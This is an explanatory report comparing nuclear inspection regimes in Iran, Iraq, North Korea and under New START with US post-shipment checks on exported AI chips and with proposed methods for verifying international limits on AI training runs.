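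Inspectors look for diversion by comparing a state's records with their own measurements. In Iran they have a figure for the opening stock of uranium but have not measured the closing stock, so they can't calculate how much is unaccounted for. If they had measured it and found 100 kg too little, that would have been evidence that Iran had diverted some.

The uranium could still be in the tunnels or under rubble, or Iran could have moved it. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had stayed where it was. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that the IAEA has seen no sign of Iran repairing the bombed plants. That is mildly reassuring, but it does not cover the plant Iran declared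 on 12 June 2025, which inspectors have never seen. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Inspectors' knowledge of a state's uranium becomes less reliable the longer they go without checking it. Suppose a government has a 2 percent chance each month of starting to divert its uranium. If inspectors check every month, catch 90 percent of diversions and find nothing, the chance that one is under way stays at about 0.2 percent. After 17 months without checks, it is 29 percent, even with no new evidence about the government. The IAEA usually aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, so 17 months is a long gap by its own standards.

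Inspectors would regain some of the lost knowledge if they returned and found the containers intact. But if they recovered and measured only 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity, and they would have to work out whether it had leaked out in the bombing or been taken away by lorry. The gap in knowledge about the centrifuges is worse because it goes back to February 2021.

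### Can a state suspend inspections because it was bombed?

Western governments say Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, which remains in force, and Grossi has repeatedly said that no circumstances allow a state to do so. At the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes them as saying that no technical obstacle prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return.

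Iran says the attackers made inspections impossible. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. In a letter of 3 November, Iran pointed to President Trump's public threats to attack its nuclear facilities again. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports Iran's latest and stronger position, from 29 November, when its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. Grossi has said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but Iran wants him to condemn these attacks in particular.

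Iran also argues that inspection data could guide further strikes. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a blog post and not a strong source, reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. The accusation would be hard to prove, and such a leak isn't needed to explain the 2025 strikes, because the main enrichment plants had been publicly known for years.

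The worry that inspections help an attacker makes more sense for the next attack than for the last one. An attacker who wanted to destroy the remaining uranium would first need to know where it is, and the IAEA is asking for that information. In its November 2025 resolution, the board told Grossi to include the locations of the stock in his reports. Those reports don't stay secret for long. News agencies had seen the confidential report of 13 November by the end of the day. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which an inspection good enough to reassure a rival also shows it where to strike.

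Some of Iran's conduct doesn't fit this explanation well. By the IAEA's count, the June 2025 strikes missed 13 declared facilities. Three are units at Bushehr, and inspectors have seen none of the other ten since the second war began. Rubble and unexploded bombs can't explain that, though fear of future strikes might. In February 2026 the IAEA also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of visiting the site. Iran did not agree, though even the drawings might have revealed the plant's location.

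The Western governments have the better legal case, but one of them, the United States, joined Israel in bombing the sites it now wants inspected. A workable compromise would probably require the IAEA to confirm quantities without telling its own board the locations, and some assurance that nobody will attack during the inspections. Arab News reports that the IAEA's November document encourages "incremental steps", and Grossi told the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo understanding could help. A few days before the November meeting, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the damaged sites would stay closed until the war had ended for good.

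### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

Iran can point to the UN's special commission on Iraq, set up after the 1991 Gulf War, as a precedent. The commission borrowed most of its staff from governments and relied on American intelligence for photographs, equipment and advice. Iraq was hiding and moving documents, so the commission began listening to the radio traffic of the units it suspected of doing this.

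In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, a former senior inspector, made similar charges. American officials replied that they had been helping the commission find weapons, and its chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let anyone use it for spying.

Inspecting Iraq's weapons was hard to separate from gathering intelligence for an attack. The security units that hid Iraq's weapons files also guarded Saddam Hussein, so knowing how they worked would help anyone planning to attack him. In December 1998, hours after the inspectors had left, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing in Iraq. Their targets included the barracks and headquarters of those units, and some analysts concluded that the target list drew on what inspectors had learned.

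Iraq kept inspectors out for the next four years. The Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. This made misuse less likely, but it couldn't make up for the missed inspections.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea went further than Iran has and eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found that it had made a false declaration about its plutonium. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council within three weeks. The Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

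In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon and mixed them up, permanently destroying evidence that inspectors had wanted to collect. Measuring selected rods whose positions they knew would have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had removed an earlier load.

A deal in October 1994 brought inspectors back to North Korea to monitor a freeze of its nuclear plant, in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, covered its cameras and expelled its last inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice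 period ten years earlier. Governments have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council discussed the matter but took no action, largely because China objected. It did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under another deal, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. In November 2010 it invited American scientists to visit and showed them a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had installed them in about a year and a half, in a building that inspectors had known as part of a fuel factory.

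### When Russia and America inspected each other

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each side could inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year. Up to ten of these inspections could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight at places such as storage sites and repair yards.

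At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads under covers that hid their design. Each inspection sampled only one missile, but repeated inspections were likely to detect widespread violations. If a fifth of Russia's missiles had carried more warheads than declared, inspecting ten missiles at random in a year would have had an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one of them.

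The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, claiming that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from getting visas and flights. The United States disputed this. The State Department declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and in February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. Iran later made a similar argument. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw but had no provision for suspending it, so the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

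The United States could respond only in kind, so it stopped sending Russia data on US weapons and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. A complaint to the Security Council would have been pointless because Russia has a veto. Reciprocity had worked for nine years because each side wanted to see the other's missiles. Once one side cared less about seeing them, reciprocity gave neither side anything more to threaten.

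The United States and Russia could still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but they could no longer check how many warheads each missile carried. The State Department reported in early 2023 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2022, although it could not determine whether this had happened. Russia said it would still keep to the limits, but nobody could verify that. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

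### How long a penalty takes

The Security Council has dealt with four nuclear referrals of Iran and North Korea:

| Case | Finding | Referral | Council's first sanctions over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | April 1993 | April 1993 | None |
| North Korea, 2003 | February 2003 | February 2003 | October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran, 2006 | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
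| Iran, 2026 | June 2025 | September 2026 | None reported by the end of November 2026 |

Even the fastest of these cases took 15 months to go from finding to sanctions. A state that has prepared everything else could turn highly enriched uranium into bomb parts within weeks. Council sanctions can punish such a state, but they will almost never arrive in time to stop it.

Sanctions under the 2015 deal returned much faster, 30 days after the complaint, and Iran's allies couldn't block them, because governments had agreed on the penalty ten years earlier. But a quick penalty is of limited use against a government that thinks admitting inspectors will get it bombed. The sanctions didn't reopen the bombed sites, and Iran cited them as a reason to abandon the Cairo understanding.

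Russia and China supported sanctions on both Iran and North Korea in 2006. Their relations with the West have since collapsed or soured, which probably explains their change of mind better than any difference in the evidence. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and eleven governments set up their own team to replace it. Lebanon24 reports that the United States is now working on a similar team for Iran. Such a team can publish what it finds about smuggling, but it has no authority over governments that never joined it, including those most likely to be trading with Iran.

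## How well are AI chips checked after export?

The United States can penalise a foreign company that misuses American AI chips by ending sales to it, without needing the Security Council. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers may receive sensitive American technology, and it sends officers abroad to visit some of them in what it calls end-use checks. A few checks take place before the sale, but most are post-shipment verifications, in which an officer checks whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them. This is the only cross-border inspection system that already covers AI chips, and it also covers machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products.

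### How an end-use check works

Export compliance specialists choose the shipments. They search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky buyers or destinations, and a supervisor approves their choices. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus, explains that the specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The last column shows the ratings of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

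| Rating | Meaning | What should follow | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the item as the rules allow | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of misuse or diversion | Watch list and an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Watch list and possible nomination to the Unverified List | 94 |

BIS uses its internal watch list to flag licence applications for closer review. The Unverified List is public, and exporters cannot use some licensing exemptions when they sell to a company on it.

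BIS told the auditors that almost 20 percent of these checks were not favorable, which it considers evidence that the checks work. But most of those were unverified, and an unverified result, such as when officers find a locked door, doesn't show that anyone broke the law. Officers found signs of a violation in about 6 percent of checks. That share rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in 2023, while the number of checks nearly tripled. BIS may have become better at choosing which shipments to check, or there may have been more smuggling to find once the controls of February 2022 took hold.

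The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of them. In 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 such officers in 10 locations and averaged about 1,500 checks a year. If those officers also carried out 88 percent of the checks, each did about one every two working days, which left little time to count thousands of chips in a data centre.

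End-use checks also include no monitoring after the officer leaves, so a company that passes one could move its servers the next day. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, leave seals and cameras behind.

### Ninety-nine unfinished checks

In June 2026 the inspector general published a second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), on post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong:

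| Fiscal year | Verifications | Exports (millions) | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | about 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 | about 14,600 |

These figures cover all exports, and the auditors did not give separate numbers for chips. They also count the verifications that BIS approved, and it carried out fewer than it approved.

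BIS had left 99 of the 642 verifications open for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. For most of the other 76, an officer had done the check, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory but the specialist had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list, so they could apply for more American goods without extra scrutiny. Five results, some of which may be among those 13, should have led to a preliminary investigation but didn't.

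BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau's record system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to open each file to find out.

The 23 missed checks concerned goods worth $1.75 million in total, and the descriptions of those goods are blacked out in the public version of the report. None of the checks concerned a large chip order, because each covered at most $664,000 of goods and a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips costs very roughly $300,000.

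BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that checks are only one part of its enforcement. The auditors replied that checks are its primary means of verifying that nobody has diverted an export. The auditors have the better argument, because a prosecution may deter other smugglers but doesn't show whether a particular server is still in its rack.

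### What could so few checks catch?

Suppose smugglers diverted 1,000 of the 1,786,369 shipments that went to China and Hong Kong in 2024, and BIS chose its 174 checks purely at random. The sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use gives the chance of reaching at least one diverted shipment:

1 − (1 − 174/1,786,369)^1,000 ≈ 9%

The officer would then still have to notice that something was wrong.

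The real figure differs because specialists look for suspicious shipments. BIS also objects to comparing its checks with all exports, since most American exports are outside its authority and many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. If only 2 percent of the shipments in 2024 were worth checking, and all 1,000 diverted ones were among them, random checks within that group would have a 99 percent chance of reaching at least one. But on average they would reach only about five of the 1,000.

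Skilled specialists could do much better than this, or worse than chance if smugglers know which warning signs the specialists look for. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks related to Russia and Belarus. Most did not say that they used BIS's main targeting guidelines, and one had not heard of them. One specialist searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another searched the past five years. None carried out a risk assessment. They went through millions of shipping records using manual searches and spreadsheets. They also didn't record why they chose each shipment, so BIS can't work out which reasons tended to uncover violations.

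The inspector general complained about inconsistent selection in 2020. BIS responded with guides, but these explained only how to enter data into its record system.

Missing records make even the completed checks hard to learn from. Auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 71 percent lacked supporting records in the system. For seven, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's trip report.

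BIS rejected the Russia audit's recommendation that it work out how many high-risk shipments it ought to check, saying a target would push officers to rush. That is a fair objection to a quota, but BIS could estimate the right number without imposing one. It could, for example, choose a tenth of its checks on licensed chip exports at random. If officers found problems in 7 percent of the targeted checks and 1 percent of the random ones, the specialists would clearly be good at picking risky shipments. Similar rates would suggest that their selection was little better than chance. Random checks would also give BIS a rough estimate of how common violations are among licensed shipments, although they would miss chips exported under a false description.

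### When a government blocks the visit

On 7 October 2022, the day the United States announced broad controls on AI chips for China, BIS adopted a policy on governments that prevent end-use checks. If the host government blocks a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on the Entity List need a licence for most or all American technology, and BIS usually refuses it. The company is therefore penalised for its government's refusal, much as Chinese companies were in the dispute over audit inspections.

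On the Chinese mainland, the commerce ministry has to arrange each visit, and American officials complained that it was arranging very few during the pandemic. BIS approved 62 verifications in China and Hong Kong combined in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023. The new policy came six days into fiscal year 2023, but in that same fiscal year China also dropped most of its pandemic restrictions, in December 2022, and reopened its borders, in January 2023.

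The best evidence for the policy comes from its first ten weeks. In mid-December 2022, BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List because it had checked them with the ministry's help. China had only just begun to lift its COVID restrictions, so the reopening can't explain many of those checks.

The jump from 62 to 238 verifications is weaker evidence. The policy probably did make China more cooperative, but it may account for only part of the increase. Some of the increase may be a recovery from the pandemic. Although 238 is also far more than the 84 verifications of fiscal year 2020, the pandemic disrupted most of that year too, so 84 may be well below the usual number. BIS was also searching for goods on their way to Russia. Its checks related to Russia and Belarus rose from 174 to 502 over the same two years, and some of those goods passed through Hong Kong, where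 visits do not depend on the ministry in Beijing. Separate figures for the mainland and Hong Kong would help show how much of the increase was due to the policy.

The threat works only on a government whose companies still have American supplies to lose. In the same week that BIS cleared the Chinese companies, it moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because the Russian government had blocked checks on them. Russia was already under heavy export controls, so the move gave its government little reason to start allowing checks.

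### How many chips are smuggled?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to work from scattered evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

One prosecution suggests the low end is unrealistic. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips, or fewer if the servers were newer and more expensive. A court has yet to rule on the charges.

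Prosecutors also allege that the group set out dummy servers to deceive people who came to check. Nuclear inspectors similarly check for dummy fuel assemblies. Counting the boxes in a warehouse would not reveal dummy servers. An officer would have to match serial numbers and see at least some of the machines running.

Court cases are slow. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and only seven had closed by the time of the audit. An investigation generally takes four to five years, and by then most of a smuggled chip's useful life is over.

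Penalties have grown, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to China, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). This was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. If a company made a 50 percent profit on such sales, a penalty of that size would deter it only if the chance of being penalized exceeded 25 percent. BIS's checks alone are unlikely to make the chance that high.

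### Getting computing power without smuggling

In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly reached China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. A Chinese company could also try to buy chips openly through a subsidiary abroad. Quartz (2026) describes uncertainty over whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to do this. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever its subsidiary is, and said this had been the rule since 2023.

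It was even easier for a Chinese AI developer to rent chips in someone else's data centre in, say, Malaysia, and use them over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' blog post, notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. It suggests that smugglers probably diverted some of these chips to China, but that there was little reason to smuggle them when renting appeared to be legal.

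An end-use check is nearly useless against the renting out of chips, because the chips stay where the exporter said they were. An officer would find all of them there and could rate the check favorable while a company in Beijing was using every one remotely.

### The conditions for selling H200 chips

In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell some AI chips directly to China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a case-by-case review. The United States raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

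To qualify, an exporter must show that sales to China will not leave American customers short, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product before export. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also caps total shipments of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

American officials can check these conditions from laboratory reports and sales records without leaving the country, which makes them unusually easy to enforce. The last condition is much harder to enforce because it requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS would have to trust the buyer's word or send an officer to inspect its customer records, and the host government could delay that visit.

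### Data centres in third countries

A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting access to chips they cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

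"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750.

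Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one. A Chinese developer could apparently stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, or 7,000 in total, although it would struggle to train one large model across them. The rule also exempts the kind of recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it starts using installed chips to serve such a customer above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

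BIS leaves most of the checking to the companies. A supplier has to obtain records showing how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. American drug law treats factories that turn away inspectors similarly.

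This is a sensible response to refusals, but it does not address false records. The supplier wants to sell chips and the operator wants to rent them out, so neither gains by investigating a customer whose Chinese owner hides behind a shell company. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once somebody rechecked their work. BIS would need officers who can recheck customer records, and its existing officers are already busy.

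The rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more information to check exports against. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but according to Katten the exemption requires monthly reports. BIS can compare these reports with manufacturers' sales records and use any discrepancies to choose which sites to visit.

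Host governments can also help check exported chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The two figures can be checked against each other. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 8,000 chips would draw about 10 megawatts. A site that declared that many chips but used only 2 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

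The United Arab Emirates got easier terms in July 2026, when BIS let the country's government and certain approved companies receive AI chips without a licence, citing the Emirates' commitment to prevent diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a licence for chips going to the Emirates unless only preapproved companies are involved. Without licence applications, BIS loses a chance to review each sale in advance, so the United States is relying heavily on the Emirates' willingness to keep that commitment.

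BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. According to the National Law Review post, BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered these rentals. An operator that expects to win in court has less reason to share its customer records.

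### Chips that report their location

BIS could check many more chips if the chips themselves showed where they were. One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

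round-trip time in milliseconds / 2 × 200 km

If a chip in southern Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 km away and cannot be in China. A slow reply shows much less, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed up the signal. He could try to extract the key that identifies the chip and put it in a different machine in Singapore, so the method depends on how well the chip is protected against tampering.

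The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification in advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. For now, location verification remains voluntary. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was building optional software that would let data centre operators see where their own chips were, but smugglers would not install it.

China has objected to American proposals to track exported chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator cited them when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. Nvidia denied that the chips had one. Chinese buyers may prefer Chinese chips, which BIS cannot check at all, to chips that send tracking data to an American company or government.

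Location reports would be most useful for deciding where to send officers. Suppose a million exported chips have to report every month. Smugglers have taken 50,000, which all stop reporting, and another 20,000 don't report because they have broken down or their owners keep them offline. About 71 percent of the chips that don't report would be smuggled. Officers could visit the last known addresses of those chips first, which would be far better than starting with a spreadsheet of every shipment. But a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would keep reporting the correct address, and an inspector would need to know who is running what on it to detect that use.

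## Could inspections verify how AI computing power is used?

Inspectors would need access to a data centre's records, network or staff to find out what a chip in another country is running. No treaty gives them that access today, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could check under one. They might have to establish how many AI chips a country has, where they are, and whether anyone has used them for a prohibited training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). They could check the number and location of declared chips with methods much like those used in nuclear safeguards. Checking what the chips did is harder, and most of the tools for it don't exist yet.

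### What a treaty might prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed limit.

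The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Some arithmetic suggests why the limit is so low. At half its peak eight-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the time a group of chips needs is

operations in the run / (number of chips × 10^15) seconds

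| H100s | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

In a little over a week, the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore secretly carry out a run that needs approval. A banned run would take the same owner two years. A large data centre could finish one between one morning and the following afternoon, so an annual visit would be useless there. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or records good enough to reconstruct what happened between visits.

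*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers an easier case, in which rules apply only to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Such rules would not affect universities and small companies.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start from a declaration listing every AI chip's serial number and location. They could then visit a data centre, pick entries from the list at random and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Labels are easy to copy, so the inspectors should also make some chips prove their identity with a secret key.

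A country may leave chips off its list, so inspectors also need supply records. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and their sales show roughly how many each country should have:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips exported − chips scrapped

A country that starts the year with 400,000 chips, receives 200,000, exports none and scraps 10,000 should end it with 590,000. If inspectors can find only 560,000, the missing 30,000 could complete a banned run in under ten hours.

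AI chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because staff can count them exactly. But if a treaty took effect now, inspectors would start with a very uncertain count of existing chips, because nobody knows how many have already been smuggled into China. Inspectors in South Africa had a similar problem with nuclear material and solved it only because the government opened its production records.

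*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor and hidden sites may be hard to detect. New training methods are also making it easier to spread training across many sites. Inspectors would locate each chip at a known point, such as when it leaves the factory, and monitor it from then on.

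They also argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Reliable location reports would require chips that protect their secret keys against a government's engineers. Inspectors who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras at the doors don't need such chips, and they could start immediately. This seems right, but it replaces a technical problem with a political one, because the host government would have to keep letting foreigners into some of the country's most valuable buildings.

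### Looking for undeclared data centres

If chips are missing from the accounts, inspectors have to look for them. A hundred thousand H100 chips would draw about 125 megawatts. Analysts could search satellite images for the large electricity supply and cooling equipment that a site of that size needs. The site's heat may also appear in infrared images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

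A thousand chips could complete a banned run in 12 days while drawing only 1.25 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide inside an ordinary factory. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what 120 H100s draw.

Power use alone also can't show whether a computer is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari writes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, and inspectors would need that figure before accusing anyone.

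Staff may be more likely than satellites to reveal a medium-sized site. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. With 100 staff, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. If fear or loyalty lowers each person's chance to 0.1 percent, these figures fall to 10 and 39 percent. Staff who know one another are also likely to stay silent together, which would lower the chance further.

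The draft treaty would draw on supply records, power data, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies, and it would allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites. But no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even while Syria was hiding weapons, so the right to request one may be of little use unless governments agree in advance on what would trigger it.

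### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors who have found the chips still have to establish what the chips were used for. The operator could keep a log of each job, with the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. An inspector would choose random intervals between snapshots, repeat the recorded steps from the first snapshot and check that the result matches the next one. If the records for 10 percent of the intervals are false, re-running 29 intervals gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record. If only 1 percent are false, the inspector has to re-run 299 for the same chance.

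The match won't always be perfect, because the same calculation can produce slightly different rounding errors on different chips. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences without letting a developer use that tolerance to conceal cheating. They would also need somewhere to run the checks, since the developer won't send its code and weights to a foreign government's computers and the inspectors can't trust the developer's own. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a data centre that both sides consider secure, though they admit that this is "a tall order".

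Re-running the logged work shows whether the log is correct, but a data centre could still leave a prohibited run out of it. To check that the log is complete, inspectors can add up the time the chips were available and subtract the time spent on verified work, a method known as compute accounting. They can rule out a violation only if the remaining time is too short for a prohibited run.

How hard this is depends on the size of the training run inspectors want to detect. The table uses the ban in the draft treaty, the level above which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk, and a higher level some researchers have proposed for the EU. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 3.65 million chip-days a year.

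| Size of run | Chip-days needed | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 11,600 | 0.3% |
| 10^25 (EU law) | 116,000 | 3.2% |
| 10^26 (proposed for the EU) | 1.16 million | 32% |

If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the chips' time, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for three runs of the size the draft treaty bans, but far too little for a run of 10^25 operations. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at a large plutonium plant, where a 1 percent measurement error can equal a bomb's worth of material. A lower limit may make the world safer if everyone keeps to it, but it also makes cheating much harder to detect.

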